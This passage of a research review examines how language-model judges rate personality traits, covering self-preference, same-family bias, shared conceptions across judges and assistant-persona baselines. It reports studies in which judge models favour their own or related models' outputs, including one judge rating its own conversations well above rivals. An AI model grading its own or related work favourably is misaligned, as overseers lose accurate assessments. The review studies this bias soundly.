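Suppose both models are right 80% of the time on questions with five options. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on 0.64 + 0.01 = 65% of questions. If these two agree on 86%, their CAPA is 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6. CAPA corrects for the expected agreement because two very accurate models will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common.

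Nine judges then marked written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since capable models resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

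A judge without an answer key has to compare each answer with its own, so it will accept mistakes that it would make itself. This can happen even if the judge doesn't favour the model's style or recognise text from a related model. Grading without an answer key is the closest parallel to the circularity argument, because a personality judge has no answer key either.

### Familiar text, style and labels

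Familiarity is one of several proposed explanations for why judges favour related text. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), and a judge usually assigns higher probabilities to text from a closely related model. Dietz and colleagues suggest that judges in effect treat probable text as good text. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family as to other answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the same-family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because some other property could raise both the text's probability and its score.

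Another explanation is style. Li and colleagues had a separate model rewrite the students' answers to remove features of style while keeping the content. This cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had almost as much effect, and changing the wording had less. The judges do not seem to have identified their students, since they did about as well as guessing when asked to. But a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. So the students' styles were clearly distinguishable, and style could influence a judge that couldn't identify the author.

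Recognition may matter more when judges score their own text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had judges guess which outputs were theirs, and these guesses clearly separated stronger from weaker self-preference. But a judge may label an output as its own because the text seems familiar or good, so this is weak evidence that recognition causes the preference.

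If style is responsible for self-preference, the preference should disappear when there is no style to notice. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, so none of the models had written the text that the judges read. The choices still differed between models, and a simple classifier could identify the model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

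The judges scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made them. After controls for the quality of the selections and the judges' severity, models scored their own selections 0.181 points higher. This advantage came from two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. Without those two judges, it was 0.003 points. The effect was also not significant in a statistical model that included all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them.

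Chae and colleagues conclude that familiarity has little influence, because each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But they inferred familiarity from the pattern of choices. The sentences all came from one list, so a judge's own selections may have been hardly more probable to it than the other selections. The experiment is better evidence that self-preference depends on the writing than evidence about which property of the writing matters.

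They then added labels to the selections. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the label was "your own selection" than when it was "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. With research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. Labels can therefore bias a judge, but they aren't necessary for self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hiding the authors' identities removed only about 8% of the bias.

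### What carries over to trait ratings

No published study appears to have measured how far judges favour related models on Big Five ratings while controlling for what the texts express. The nearest evidence comes from MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health conversations that judges score for empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models take part in these conversations and judge both their own and each other's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own conversations 1.45 points above the next best model's on a five-point scale. The other four judges placed Claude between 0.18 points below and 0.77 points above the best of the other models. Claude may have favoured its own style, or it may have applied a particular standard of good support that its own replies tended to meet. The scores also combine empathy with the other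 qualities, and more of each is supposed to be better.

For traits, those two explanations predict different errors. A judge that simply favours related text should make its author look good. It would raise scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower them for neuroticism, even if the target was told to sound anxious. A judge that shares the target's conception of the trait should instead find each display more convincing, and give higher neuroticism scores to the anxious text and lower ones to the calm text. With invented neuroticism scores from 1 to 5, the difference would look like this:

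| Target's instruction | Unrelated judge | Related judge that favours the text | Related judge that shares the conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound anxious | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Sound calm | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Favouritism would matter little in a study like *PERSONA*, which compares texts by one target at different steering strengths, because a constant shift in the ratings cancels out. It would matter if researchers used a Claude judge to compare the agreeableness of GPT and Claude models. A conception of the trait shared by judge and target is worse for the steering study, since it makes the method look more effective than it is. Both errors could occur together. A judge's preference for related text might also have no effect on trait ratings, because the judge isn't asked which text is better.

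The percentages from quality studies are a poor guide to the likely size of either error in personality grading. The teacher-student result probably applies to personality grading too, because a student that copies its teacher's style is also likely to copy how the teacher portrays an anxious person. The effect of labels is harder to predict, because the "own" label moved scores for different qualities in different directions. It is safest to leave authorship out of the judge's prompt.

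Awuni and colleagues' method also applies here with a small change. Researchers could have models from several families write anxious and calm texts, have a judge from each family score all of them, and calculate the family lift separately for each kind of text. Lifts in the same direction would suggest favouritism, while lifts in opposite directions would suggest a family-specific conception of anxiety. Controlling for human ratings, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues do, would also help isolate family effects. Neither method can detect a stereotype that every family shares.

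## Judging across families, and what a panel of judges cannot remove

When a judge may favour models from its own family, the usual remedy is to use a judge from another developer, or a panel of judges from several. This is inexpensive and deals with same-family favouritism. Researchers also offer it as an answer to circularity, which is a stronger claim, because judges from different developers may still rate a trait using the same conception of it.

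A judge from an unrelated model family can still judge personality poorly. In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*, Google's Gemini judged two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that explained a poem, one instructed to be introverted and the other extroverted. Gemini often labelled replies introverted whichever agent wrote them. Even for the extroverted agent, which used emojis in every conversation, the extrovert label was only slightly more common. The reason Gemini gave most often was detailed explanation, which anyone explaining a poem should provide. So a judge can also miss a stereotyped display of personality, apparently because it mistakes what the task requires for a trait.

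### PERSONA's check against human experts

Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence for judging across families. Their main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored steered answers from 0 to 100, and they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same kind of answers on the same scale. For every trait pole and steering strength, the three judges' averages were within 3.4 points of each other. At the highest strength for "inventive", the averages were 96.1, 95.5 and 96.8.

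The comparison with people used a separate set of 200 answers. For each of the ten poles, the researchers took five questionnaire items rewritten as everyday scenarios and had the target answer each one at four steering strengths. Three experts in personality psychology, with doctorates in AI and sociology, rated every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing the steering strength. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same answers on the same scale.

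For each pole, Feng and colleagues correlated each judge's ratings with the experts' average rating. The mean of the ten correlations was 0.91 for each judge, and none was below 0.87. The judges' average ratings were also close to the experts', at 3.28 for each judge and 3.29 for the experts.

These results make it unlikely that steering only appeared to work because of a quirk in OpenAI's judge, or that the judges relied on signals people cannot read. But Claude was less independent as a judge than it seems, because an earlier Claude model wrote both the contrasting instructions behind the steering directions and the rubric for the test scored from 0 to 100.

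### What a wide range does to a correlation

Feng and colleagues spread the 200 answers over steering strengths from −1 to +2. In their other test, the same strengths moved GPT-4.1-mini's average score for "careless" from 0.7 to 96.2 out of 100. Any rater who can tell a careless answer from a careful one will put such answers in roughly the right order. Judges usually face a harder task, such as comparing two models that differ only slightly.

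A simple formula shows how much of a correlation the spread can produce:

r = p + (1 − p) × r_within

Here p is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from steering strength, and r_within is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' ratings of answers written at the same strength. The formula assumes that p is the same for the judge and the experts, and that they agree perfectly about the effect of steering. An overall correlation of 0.91 requires an r_within of 0.70 if p is 0.7, which would be good agreement, but only 0.10 if p is 0.9. We can't tell from the published correlations which case applies.

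Spread may not explain everything. In the other test, steering hardly worked for "self-interested", raising the average score only from 4.8 to 20.8. Yet the two judges still correlated with the experts at 0.89 and 0.90 on this pole. But the two tests used different questions, and the answers in the human check may have varied more. Each correlation is also based on only 20 answers, so a value of 0.91 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.96.

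The check therefore supports using these judges to tell strongly steered answers from weakly steered ones. It is much weaker evidence that they can rank ordinary answers. It also measures only what readers perceive, because the experts, like the judges, saw only the text.

### A second judge for generated pictures

*Trait Collapse in Text-to-Image Generation* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second judge in another medium, illustrated stories, where the aim is for characters to keep the same personality from one picture to the next. GPT-4o turns a character's Big Five profile into behaviour and then into visible cues, such as posture and gaze, which go into the instructions for an image model. GPT-4o also judges the pictures by inferring a profile from each one, and the researchers measure how closely this matches the intended profile. A score of 1 means the two profiles deviate from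 the midpoint of the scale in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Tong and colleagues recognised that the judge might share the assumptions about cues and traits that went into the pictures. They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash rescore 80 matched pairs of pictures, made with and without the method, from each of three image models. With the method, the average match rose from 0.534 to 0.607 for Qwen-Image-2512 and from 0.540 to 0.599 for FLUX.1-dev, and both gains were statistically significant in one-sided tests. SDXL's gain, from 0.426 to 0.481, was not significant. Gemini's and GPT-4o's scores for individual pictures correlated at 0.60, which is well below the agreement in the PERSONA check and about the same as GPT-4o's rank correlation with human annotators (0.61).

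The gains were even larger, at 0.11 and 0.10 for the first two models, when Gemini had to infer the profile without any information about the character's personality. Tong and colleagues argue that keyword recognition alone can't easily explain this. They are probably right, but Gemini doesn't need keywords if it has learned that people associate an open posture with extraversion. The method adds cues of this kind, from a list that 18 psychology-trained raters had validated partly by matching cues to traits. Gemini's scores show that GPT-4o is not the only model that makes these associations, but they are not evidence that the associations are accurate. Accuracy hardly matters for a fictional character, because the picture is meant to convey a personality to the audience.

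### What averaging removes

The earlier equation for a judge's score makes the limit of a panel exact:

judge score = aV + bS + fF + error

Suppose that k judges from k different families score the same text, and that a researcher averages their scores. Valid expression (V) and the shared component (S) are the same for every judge, so the average contains as much of them as before. The family-specific parts (F) and the random errors differ from judge to judge and partly cancel out, which reduces their variance to 1/k of what it was. The correlation between the panel's average and valid expression is then

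a / √(a² + b² + (f² + e²)/k)

where e² is the variance of the random error. With the invented weights used earlier (a = 0.3, b = 0.8 and f = 0.4), e² is 0.11. The last column of the table compares each panel with another of the same size, drawn from other families.

| Panel | Correlation with V | Correlation with a similar panel |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Three judges from one family | 0.31 | 0.79 |
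| Three judges from three families | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited judges, all from different families | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Another panel of three judges would nearly reproduce the first panel's scores, which makes a panel look much more trustworthy than a single judge, but its scores correlate hardly any better with valid expression. Even with unlimited judges, when the scores would be perfectly reproducible, that correlation would be only 0.35.

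Swapping a and b still leaves the agreement between judges unchanged. After the swap, the correlation with V rises from 0.80 for one judge to 0.88 for three from different families, and could approach 0.94 with more judges. Averaging is therefore well worth doing if the judges mostly respond to valid expression.

Panels are more useful for exposing problems. When judges from different families give the same text very different scores, at least some of them must be wrong or measuring different things. The equation also assumes that all judges share S completely. If some families understand a trait somewhat differently, the difference behaves like F and averages out.

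### A possible link between judges and self-reports

A conception shared by judge and target should show up outside the text being judged, for instance in how the target describes itself. Juan Manuel Contreras's *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* makes it possible to test this by comparing how models describe themselves with how people and other models judge their replies.

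The 25 models came from 17 developers. Each answered a questionnaire 30 times, with items such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The items were about the behaviour of chat models and formed five dimensions:

- *responsiveness*: adapting to the user, structuring the answer and engaging with the topic;
- *deference*: staying within the request and withholding judgement;
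- *guardedness*: caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests;
- *boldness*: originality, confidence and strong opinions;
- *verbosity*: disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

Responsiveness is close to the assistant persona, the helpful character that chat models show by default.

Contreras then sent every model 20 everyday requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors, rated the replies on the five dimensions. No judge rated a model from its own provider, so the ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had two judges instead of three. In addition, 151 online participants gave 906 ratings to 300 of the replies. Contreras averaged the scores for each model and calculated the correlations across the 25 models:

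| Dimension | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed moderately well about every dimension except deference. They agreed less about individual replies, with correlations from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, even though Contreras had chosen the 300 replies to cover the full range of the judges' scores. These figures are far below the 0.91 in the PERSONA check, possibly in part because nobody had steered these models and because most replies had only a few ratings, from non-experts.

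Models' self-reports mostly had little relation to the ratings from either judges or people. The exception was responsiveness, where self-reports matched the judges' ratings (0.53) much more closely than people's (0.18). A researcher who compared the self-reports only with the judges' ratings would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well. Contreras suggests that training may give models a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which affects how they describe themselves and rate others. If so, using several judges and barring them from rating models from their own provider did not remove the effect of that standard.

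### The common-factor bound

Noise could also explain why the human ratings correlate less with self-report. People rated only 300 replies, while the judges rated all 2,500, so the human averages are noisier. Their reliability for responsiveness was only 0.47. Noise weakens correlations, so the difference could appear even if people and judges were responding to exactly the same thing.

Contreras tested this simpler possibility by assuming that a single common factor, such as real responsiveness, accounts for all three correlations. Call the correlations of self-report, people's ratings and judges' ratings with this factor s, h and j, and assume that none is negative. Then:

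- self-report and people correlate at s × h;
- self-report and judges correlate at s × j;
- people and judges correlate at h × j.

Multiplying the last two gives s × h × j². Since j cannot exceed 1, this product cannot exceed s × h. So if there is a single common factor, the correlation between self-report and people must be at least as large as the product of the other two. For responsiveness, that minimum is 0.32, calculated from the unrounded figures, but the observed correlation is 0.18.

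Noise in the human ratings can't explain such a shortfall, because it lowers h, which scales both sides of the comparison equally. The bound is therefore a better test than directly comparing 0.18 with 0.53. A shortfall would mean that judges and self-reports share something that human ratings lack.

With only 25 models, however, chance could have produced it. The 95% interval for the difference between the observed correlation and the minimum runs from −0.36 to +0.07, so the data do not rule out a single common factor. The direct comparison of 0.18 with 0.53 was significant (p = 0.042), but noise in the human ratings can affect that comparison.

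### Controls and caveats

Judges and self-reports might agree because both reflect something superficial, such as long answers with headings. Contreras therefore controlled for each model's average length, formatting and rate of exclamation marks. For responsiveness, the correlation between self-report and judges rose to 0.67, while the correlation between self-report and people was 0.30 and not significant. That is still below the product of the self-report–judge and judge–people correlations, about 0.39, though the shortfall is smaller than before. The judges' ratings of verbosity, by contrast, depended heavily on length, correlating at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The standard corrections for length would therefore help with verbosity but would not remove whatever links judges to self-reports of responsiveness.

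Contreras calls the evidence suggestive rather than established, and there are good reasons for caution:

- The significant result is one test without a correction for multiple comparisons, and it would not survive a correction across the five dimensions.
- Only responsiveness shows a clear link between self-report and judges.
- Several models come from the same developer, so the 25 are not fully independent. Leaving out any one developer kept the correlation between self-report and judges at 0.47 to 0.59, however.
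- The three judges agreed with one another less on responsiveness than Contreras had required in advance (0.53 instead of 0.65).
- An earlier version of the analysis did formally reject a single common factor. Contreras later found that it had averaged items pointing in opposite directions, and the corrected scores no longer support that conclusion.

The study also differs from most personality grading because nobody told the models to display a trait. It can detect only a conception that models share and people lack. A stereotype common to both would raise the correlation between the judges' ratings and human ratings, and so look like evidence that the judges are accurate.

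### Auditing judges for shared errors

When questions have right answers, researchers can directly measure how much judges depend on each other. Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, as did Hossain and colleagues. Some overlap is inevitable because all models fail hard questions more often. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether two models fail together more often than question difficulty would predict.

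The researchers first estimate how likely each model is to fail a question of a given difficulty. If two models each fail 20% of the questions at some level and their errors are independent, they should fail the same question 4% of the time. If they do so 10% of the time, the excess is six percentage points. The researchers average this excess over all questions, giving easy questions more weight because a shared failure there is more surprising. A second measure counts how often two models choose the same wrong option, beyond what that option's general popularity would predict.

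Kuai and colleagues applied both measures to 18 models from six families, using 1,000 biology and psychology questions. They found significant dependence within and between families, including between GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then had three models judge answers to law and business questions. The more a judge's errors depended on those of the model it was judging, the more often it accepted that model's wrong answers, relative to its usual standard. For the two measures, the rank correlations were 0.51 and 0.52 on these questions, and 0.44 and 0.46 on a set of mathematics problems. The mathematics result for the first measure is fragile because it was significant for only one of the six weightings they tried.

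As a possible remedy, Kuai and colleagues reduced the weight of judges that depended on each other or on the target. With this weighting, a panel of three judges reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for a simple majority vote. But weighting the judges by their individual accuracy gave 88.1%, so accounting for dependence added only 0.1 percentage points.

Even a more successful version could not remove the shared component. If every judge's score contains bS, then so does any weighted average of the scores, provided that the weights add up to 1. The audit would also have trouble finding S, because it can identify pairs of unusually similar models but cannot recognise an error common to all of them. It estimates a question's difficulty from how many of the other models fail it. An error shared by all 18 models would therefore make a question look hard, and the method would treat their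 shared failure as expected. A wrong option that every model chooses would likewise count as generally popular.

Trait ratings pose a more basic obstacle, because the audit requires knowing which answers are wrong. Researchers could adapt it to personality if they had texts by people whose traits they had measured in some other way. They could then subtract the measured trait from each judge's score to get that judge's error, and check whether the errors of different judges are correlated. Unlike a comparison among the judges alone, this would also reveal an error that every judge makes.

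## Judges trained toward the traits they rate, and the assistant as zero point

Developers train chat models to be warm, calm and careful, and researchers then use those models to rate texts on the same traits. This training could cause errors that all judges share, even across model families. Contreras suggests that models learn a common standard of a good assistant, which is one version of this worry but combines two separate problems.

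A judge that has a trait may rate that trait differently because of it, and it is hard to predict whether the scores will be too high or too low. A warm judge might rate a curt note as warm, or it might give ordinary kindness a low score. A separate problem arises if the judge treats assistant prose as the middle of the scale, because it will then rate an average person's email as tense and careless. A gruff judge could make this second mistake too if it used the same midpoint.

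Both effects fit into a simple equation for a five-point scale:

score = 3 + k(d − z) + p

Here d is how strongly the text displays the trait, and k is how fast the score rises with d. The judge's zero point, z, is the level it treats as neutral, and p is the number of points it adds or subtracts because of its own character. If z and p are the same for every text, they cancel out when one judge compares texts. They matter when someone calls a model "highly agreeable" based on its score alone.

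### A default persona is a particular character

In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for the assistant persona in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. None was among the most capable models even then.

The researchers first drew up 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from consultants and gamers to ghosts and hives. Claude wrote five instructions for each role, and the target answered the same 240 questions under each instruction. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether each answer was really in character. The researchers discarded the failures and averaged the activations for each role. They also had each model answer the questions as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

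axis = mean(h | default assistant) − mean(h | fully played roles)

In Qwen, the traits at the assistant end included transparent, grounded and flexible, and those at the other end enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits in place of the roles, the main dimension ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. Several of these words describe the Big Five traits that judges rate.

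A model without instructions has a default persona that is extreme in one respect and unremarkable in others. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differ most. The first direction closely resembled the Assistant Axis, and the roles had similar positions along it in all three models. The default assistant was only 3% of the way from one extreme to the other on this direction, but between 27% and 50% of the way on the next nine. The centre of this space doesn't represent an average person, because it depends on which roles were included, and some, such as the leviathan, aren't human.

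The default also differs somewhat between models. The traits closest to it included calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and meticulous for Qwen, and patient and diplomatic for Llama.

Part of the assistant's character seems to come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues steered versions of Gemma and Llama from before post-training and let them complete the phrase "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant end produced more words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful" and, in Gemma, fewer words related to extraversion and neuroticism.

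A judge is probably close to its default persona while grading. Evaluator, reviewer and examiner were among the roles nearest the assistant end, and clearly defined tasks kept models near that end during conversations. This makes both problems more plausible, but it doesn't show that a judge compares texts with its own character.

### What unsteered models score

Feng and colleagues report how GPT-4.1-mini scored their target, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any steering. Each pole has its own scale from 0 to 100.

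| Dimension | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Dependable: 93.5 | Careless: 2.8 |
| Agreeableness | Compassionate: 90.8 | Self-interested: 7.7 |
| Neuroticism | Nervous: 13.0 | Calm: 96.1 |
| Extraversion | Outgoing: 45.4 | Solitary: 30.5 |
| Openness | Inventive: 63.3 | Consistent: 51.1 |

If the judge had treated assistant prose as neutral, opposite poles should have received similar, middling scores. Openness roughly fit this pattern, and extraversion fit it less clearly. On the other three dimensions, the judge scored ordinary assistant answers as almost perfect examples of the desirable pole. The strong version of the zero-point problem therefore does not hold for these three traits, at least when a rubric describes the pole and a score of 0 means the pole is absent.

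A score of 96 for calm doesn't show how calm the model's answers are compared with people's. Feng and colleagues did not have the judge score any human answers, so the average person's answers to the same questions might score 60 or 95.

A similar profile appears when models describe themselves. *SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced, a 163-item questionnaire based on Cattell's 16 factors. The models rated how accurately each statement described them, and their answers were scored from 1 to 5. Their averages were 4.6 to 4.9 for warmth, 4.6 to 5.0 for emotional stability, and 1.7 to 2.2 for anxiety. Gregariousness was lower than warmth, at 2.2 to 3.0, just as "outgoing" was lower than "compassionate" in *PERSONA*.

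These scores didn't involve a judge, so they are some evidence that the profile doesn't come only from the judge. But the common standard that Contreras suggests could shape models' self-descriptions as well as their ratings. Chittem and colleagues also compare the scores with people's only loosely, by assuming that human averages are near the middle of the scale.

### Target, judge or both

The unsteered scores may be high because the target writes unusually calm and careful answers, because the judge adds points for calm and care, or both. In the equation, a high d, a high p and a low z all have the same effect on the score, so one average can't separate them.

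Feng and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect the target, because their three judges' averages for unsteered answers never differed by more than 2.1 points. But the judges could also agree because they share a standard.

The human experts provide better evidence. On the scale from 1 to 5, neither judge's average differed from theirs by more than 0.08 points for any pole. If the judges greatly inflated scores for calm or dependability, the experts must have done so too. They may have, because they read only one chat model's answers and could have adjusted to its usual style. The experts' averages of 4.28 for "dependable" and 3.98 for "calm", which Feng and colleagues take as confirmation that the unsteered target scores high, cover all four steering strengths. The paper does not report the experts' ratings of the unsteered answers separately.

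Even if the scores are accurate, they apply only to the kinds of questions the target answered. In conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the Assistant Axis. Requests for practical advice kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. A target that scores 96 for calm on *PERSONA*'s questions, which mostly ask for advice, might score lower with a distressed user.

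### Evidence from human writing

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers rated authors as less extraverted and slightly more agreeable after GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro or Llama 3 (all now outdated) polished their texts. This evidence about the target does not depend on a language-model judge.

The rewriting hardly changed the meaning, as 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. A model can therefore change how an author comes across just by tidying the prose, and at least some of the assistant profile is in the text itself. But the shift in agreeableness was too small to explain a score above 90. The classifiers were also weak. Their average F1 for personality was 0.66 on the original texts, compared with 0.51 for random guessing, and they had not been trained on model-written text.

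An older study is more informative about the judge because it holds the text constant and changes the rater. In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Czech adults and adolescents to write four letters each: a job application, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology. A March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, now outdated, rated the letters using four versions of a prompt, and two people rated the same letters.

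Derner and colleagues found what they call a positivity bias in ChatGPT's personality ratings. With every prompt, its average ratings were higher than both human raters' for extraversion and agreeableness and lower for neuroticism. ChatGPT and the humans rated the same letters, so the difference must come from the raters. Among 200 letters by people who described themselves as highly neurotic, ChatGPT gave a high neuroticism score to between 11 and 62, depending on the prompt, while the two human raters did so for 120 and 81. The humans did better partly by giving high scores more freely, since both also overestimated the group's average neuroticism.

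The bias is less uniform when ChatGPT's ratings are compared with the writers' self-reports. ChatGPT clearly overestimated extraversion, but its average for agreeableness was almost right, and it underestimated openness with three of the four prompts.

The results are the reverse of what we would expect from a judge whose zero point is a calm, kind assistant. Such a judge should have rated these writers as more nervous and less agreeable than the human raters did. The bias fits better with a judge that attributes its own good qualities to others. It also fits with a general tendency to avoid unflattering judgments, which Derner and colleagues link to training on human feedback. Newer judges may not have the same bias.

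### How assistant prose differs from users' prose

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) examines language models that play the user rather than the assistant. Developers often test chat models on these simulated users, which tend to be too cooperative and to keep going when real people would give up.

The researchers had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They used the difference between the average activations for the two perspectives as a direction for the user role. Most of the 20 assistant traits they tested pointed away from it, and accommodating, rational and cooperative pointed furthest away. Patient and deferential pointed slightly towards it, so the two roles aren't complete opposites.

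They then gave Qwen everyday goals, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, and had it write a request for help. A model judge scored how much the requests resembled those of real users, who tend to write briefly and informally and to reveal information gradually. On a scale from 1 to 5, the requests averaged 1.51 without steering, 3.76 with steering towards the user role and 1.05 towards the assistant. The unsteered model was already close to the assistant end, though the remaining distance may be larger than it appears because scores can't go below 1.

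Assistant prose would therefore be a poor zero point for rating what people write to chat models. A blunt seven-word request may be ordinary for a user but still look cold beside a typical assistant reply. The study also shows that a judge can use a different standard. With a rubric that described real users, the judge gave the assistant-like requests low scores, and its scores correlated at 0.80 with human ratings.

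Steering a model away from the assistant does not produce a reliable substitute for human writing. In simulated maths lessons, Jeong and colleagues found that the strongest steering made Qwen express doubt in 57% of its messages, compared with 34% for real students, and make mistakes in 25%, compared with 10%. A comparison sample made this way would exaggerate how much students struggle.

### One reply, two baselines

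Suppose a judge rates a chat model's reply from 0 to 4 on three traits. We can compare the scores with the same judge's ratings of human writing or of other assistant replies. The human figures below are the averages and standard deviations of the ratings ChatGPT gave the 620 Czech letters when given the simplest prompt. The reply's scores and the assistant figures are invented. The percentiles assume normal distributions, which such ratings only roughly follow.

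| Trait | Reply | Human letters: mean (SD) | Assistant replies: mean (SD) | Percentile among letters | Percentile among assistant replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.4 | 2.78 (0.52) | 3.7 (0.3) | 88 | 16 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 2.69 (0.55) | 2.4 (0.4) | 71 | 93 |
| Neuroticism | 1.2 | 1.81 (0.61) | 0.6 (0.3) | 16 | 98 |

The reply would rank as about the 12th most agreeable among 100 human letters, but about the 84th among 100 assistant replies. The order of the traits also reverses, with agreeableness standing out most by human standards and nervousness by assistant standards. Both descriptions are correct. A company choosing between chat models needs the assistant baseline, while anyone claiming that a model is more agreeable than most people needs the human one.

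Comparing the reply with human texts scored by the same judge also removes the constants in the earlier equation:

score of reply − mean score of human texts = k(d of reply − mean d of human texts)

The zero point z and the own-character points p cancel, and dividing by the standard deviation removes k. This works only if the judge treats both kinds of text alike. If the judge gave extra credit to text by related models, for instance, that bias would remain.

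The human scores therefore need to come from the judge. If we use the Czech writers' self-reports instead, the reply is at the 79th percentile for agreeableness and the 78th for extraversion, so the clear difference between the two traits almost disappears. The scale's midpoint of 2 is also an unsafe guess for the human average, since the writers rated their own agreeableness well above it, at 2.73 on average.

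The human texts should also have a similar purpose to the reply, since a holiday letter is a poor comparison for an answer to a customer. Preferably, they should be written without help from a language model. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* reports that rewriting with a language model generally reduced the variance in the complexity of people's writing, by between 21% and 50% where the reduction was significant. If the variance in trait scores fell similarly, say by 36%, their standard deviation would fall by 20%. The same reply would then look 25% further from the average, measured in standard deviations, even if the average had not moved.

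### Changing the judge's character

A human baseline can correct for a judge's character without showing whether that character affects its ratings. To test for an effect, researchers would have to change the judge and keep the texts fixed.

One experiment by Jeong and colleagues comes close. They showed Qwen real conversations and had it predict, after each turn, whether the user would give up or continue. It predicted that the user would give up in 48% of the conversations without steering and in 67% with strong steering towards the user role. Steering did not make it more accurate, and it picked the right turn in 4.4% of the conversations in both conditions. So steering a model towards a different role can change its verdict on the same text. But the model was predicting what a user would do, not rating the user's personality.

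Researchers could train copies of one open model to be warm, cold, anxious or calm, using conversations that involve no rating. Each copy would then rate traits in the same human letters and assistant replies, using the same prompt. The letter writers would already have completed questionnaires, and their friends would have rated them.

If a judge's own character matters, the warm and cold copies should differ mainly in their ratings of warmth, and the anxious and calm copies in their ratings of neuroticism. Higher warmth ratings from the warm copy would mean that it rates others as more like itself, and lower ones that it rates them against a higher standard. The researchers could test the zero point by adding a few typical human texts to the prompt as examples of the middle of the scale. If every copy then scored the other human texts closer to the middle, the judges had probably been using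 a different zero point before. If neither the training nor the examples affected the ratings, both worries would be much weaker.

Steering would change the judge more quickly than training, but the results would be harder to interpret. Adding a "warm" direction to the activations while the judge reads might make the text seem warmer without changing the judge's character. Training avoids this problem but can make a model worse at following instructions. The copies should therefore also rate something unrelated to personality, such as how formal each text is, and another copy should receive the same amount of training on neutral conversations. If the warm copy's formality ratings changed as much as its warmth ratings, the training probably altered how it uses the scale.

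## Trait-labelled datasets written and checked by language models

Training a model to be warm or anxious takes thousands of texts labelled with the trait. Few human-written texts have these labels, because the writers would have to fill in a questionnaire and agree to share their writing. Many researchers therefore have a language model write the texts, and some have it check the labels as well.

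### One model in every role

Dan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *P-Tailor*, built a dataset in which GPT-3.5, long since replaced, did nearly all the work. They started from essays by students who had also reported their own Big Five traits, and then took three steps:

1. They split the essays into sentences, and GPT-3.5 picked out those that showed the writer's labelled trait.
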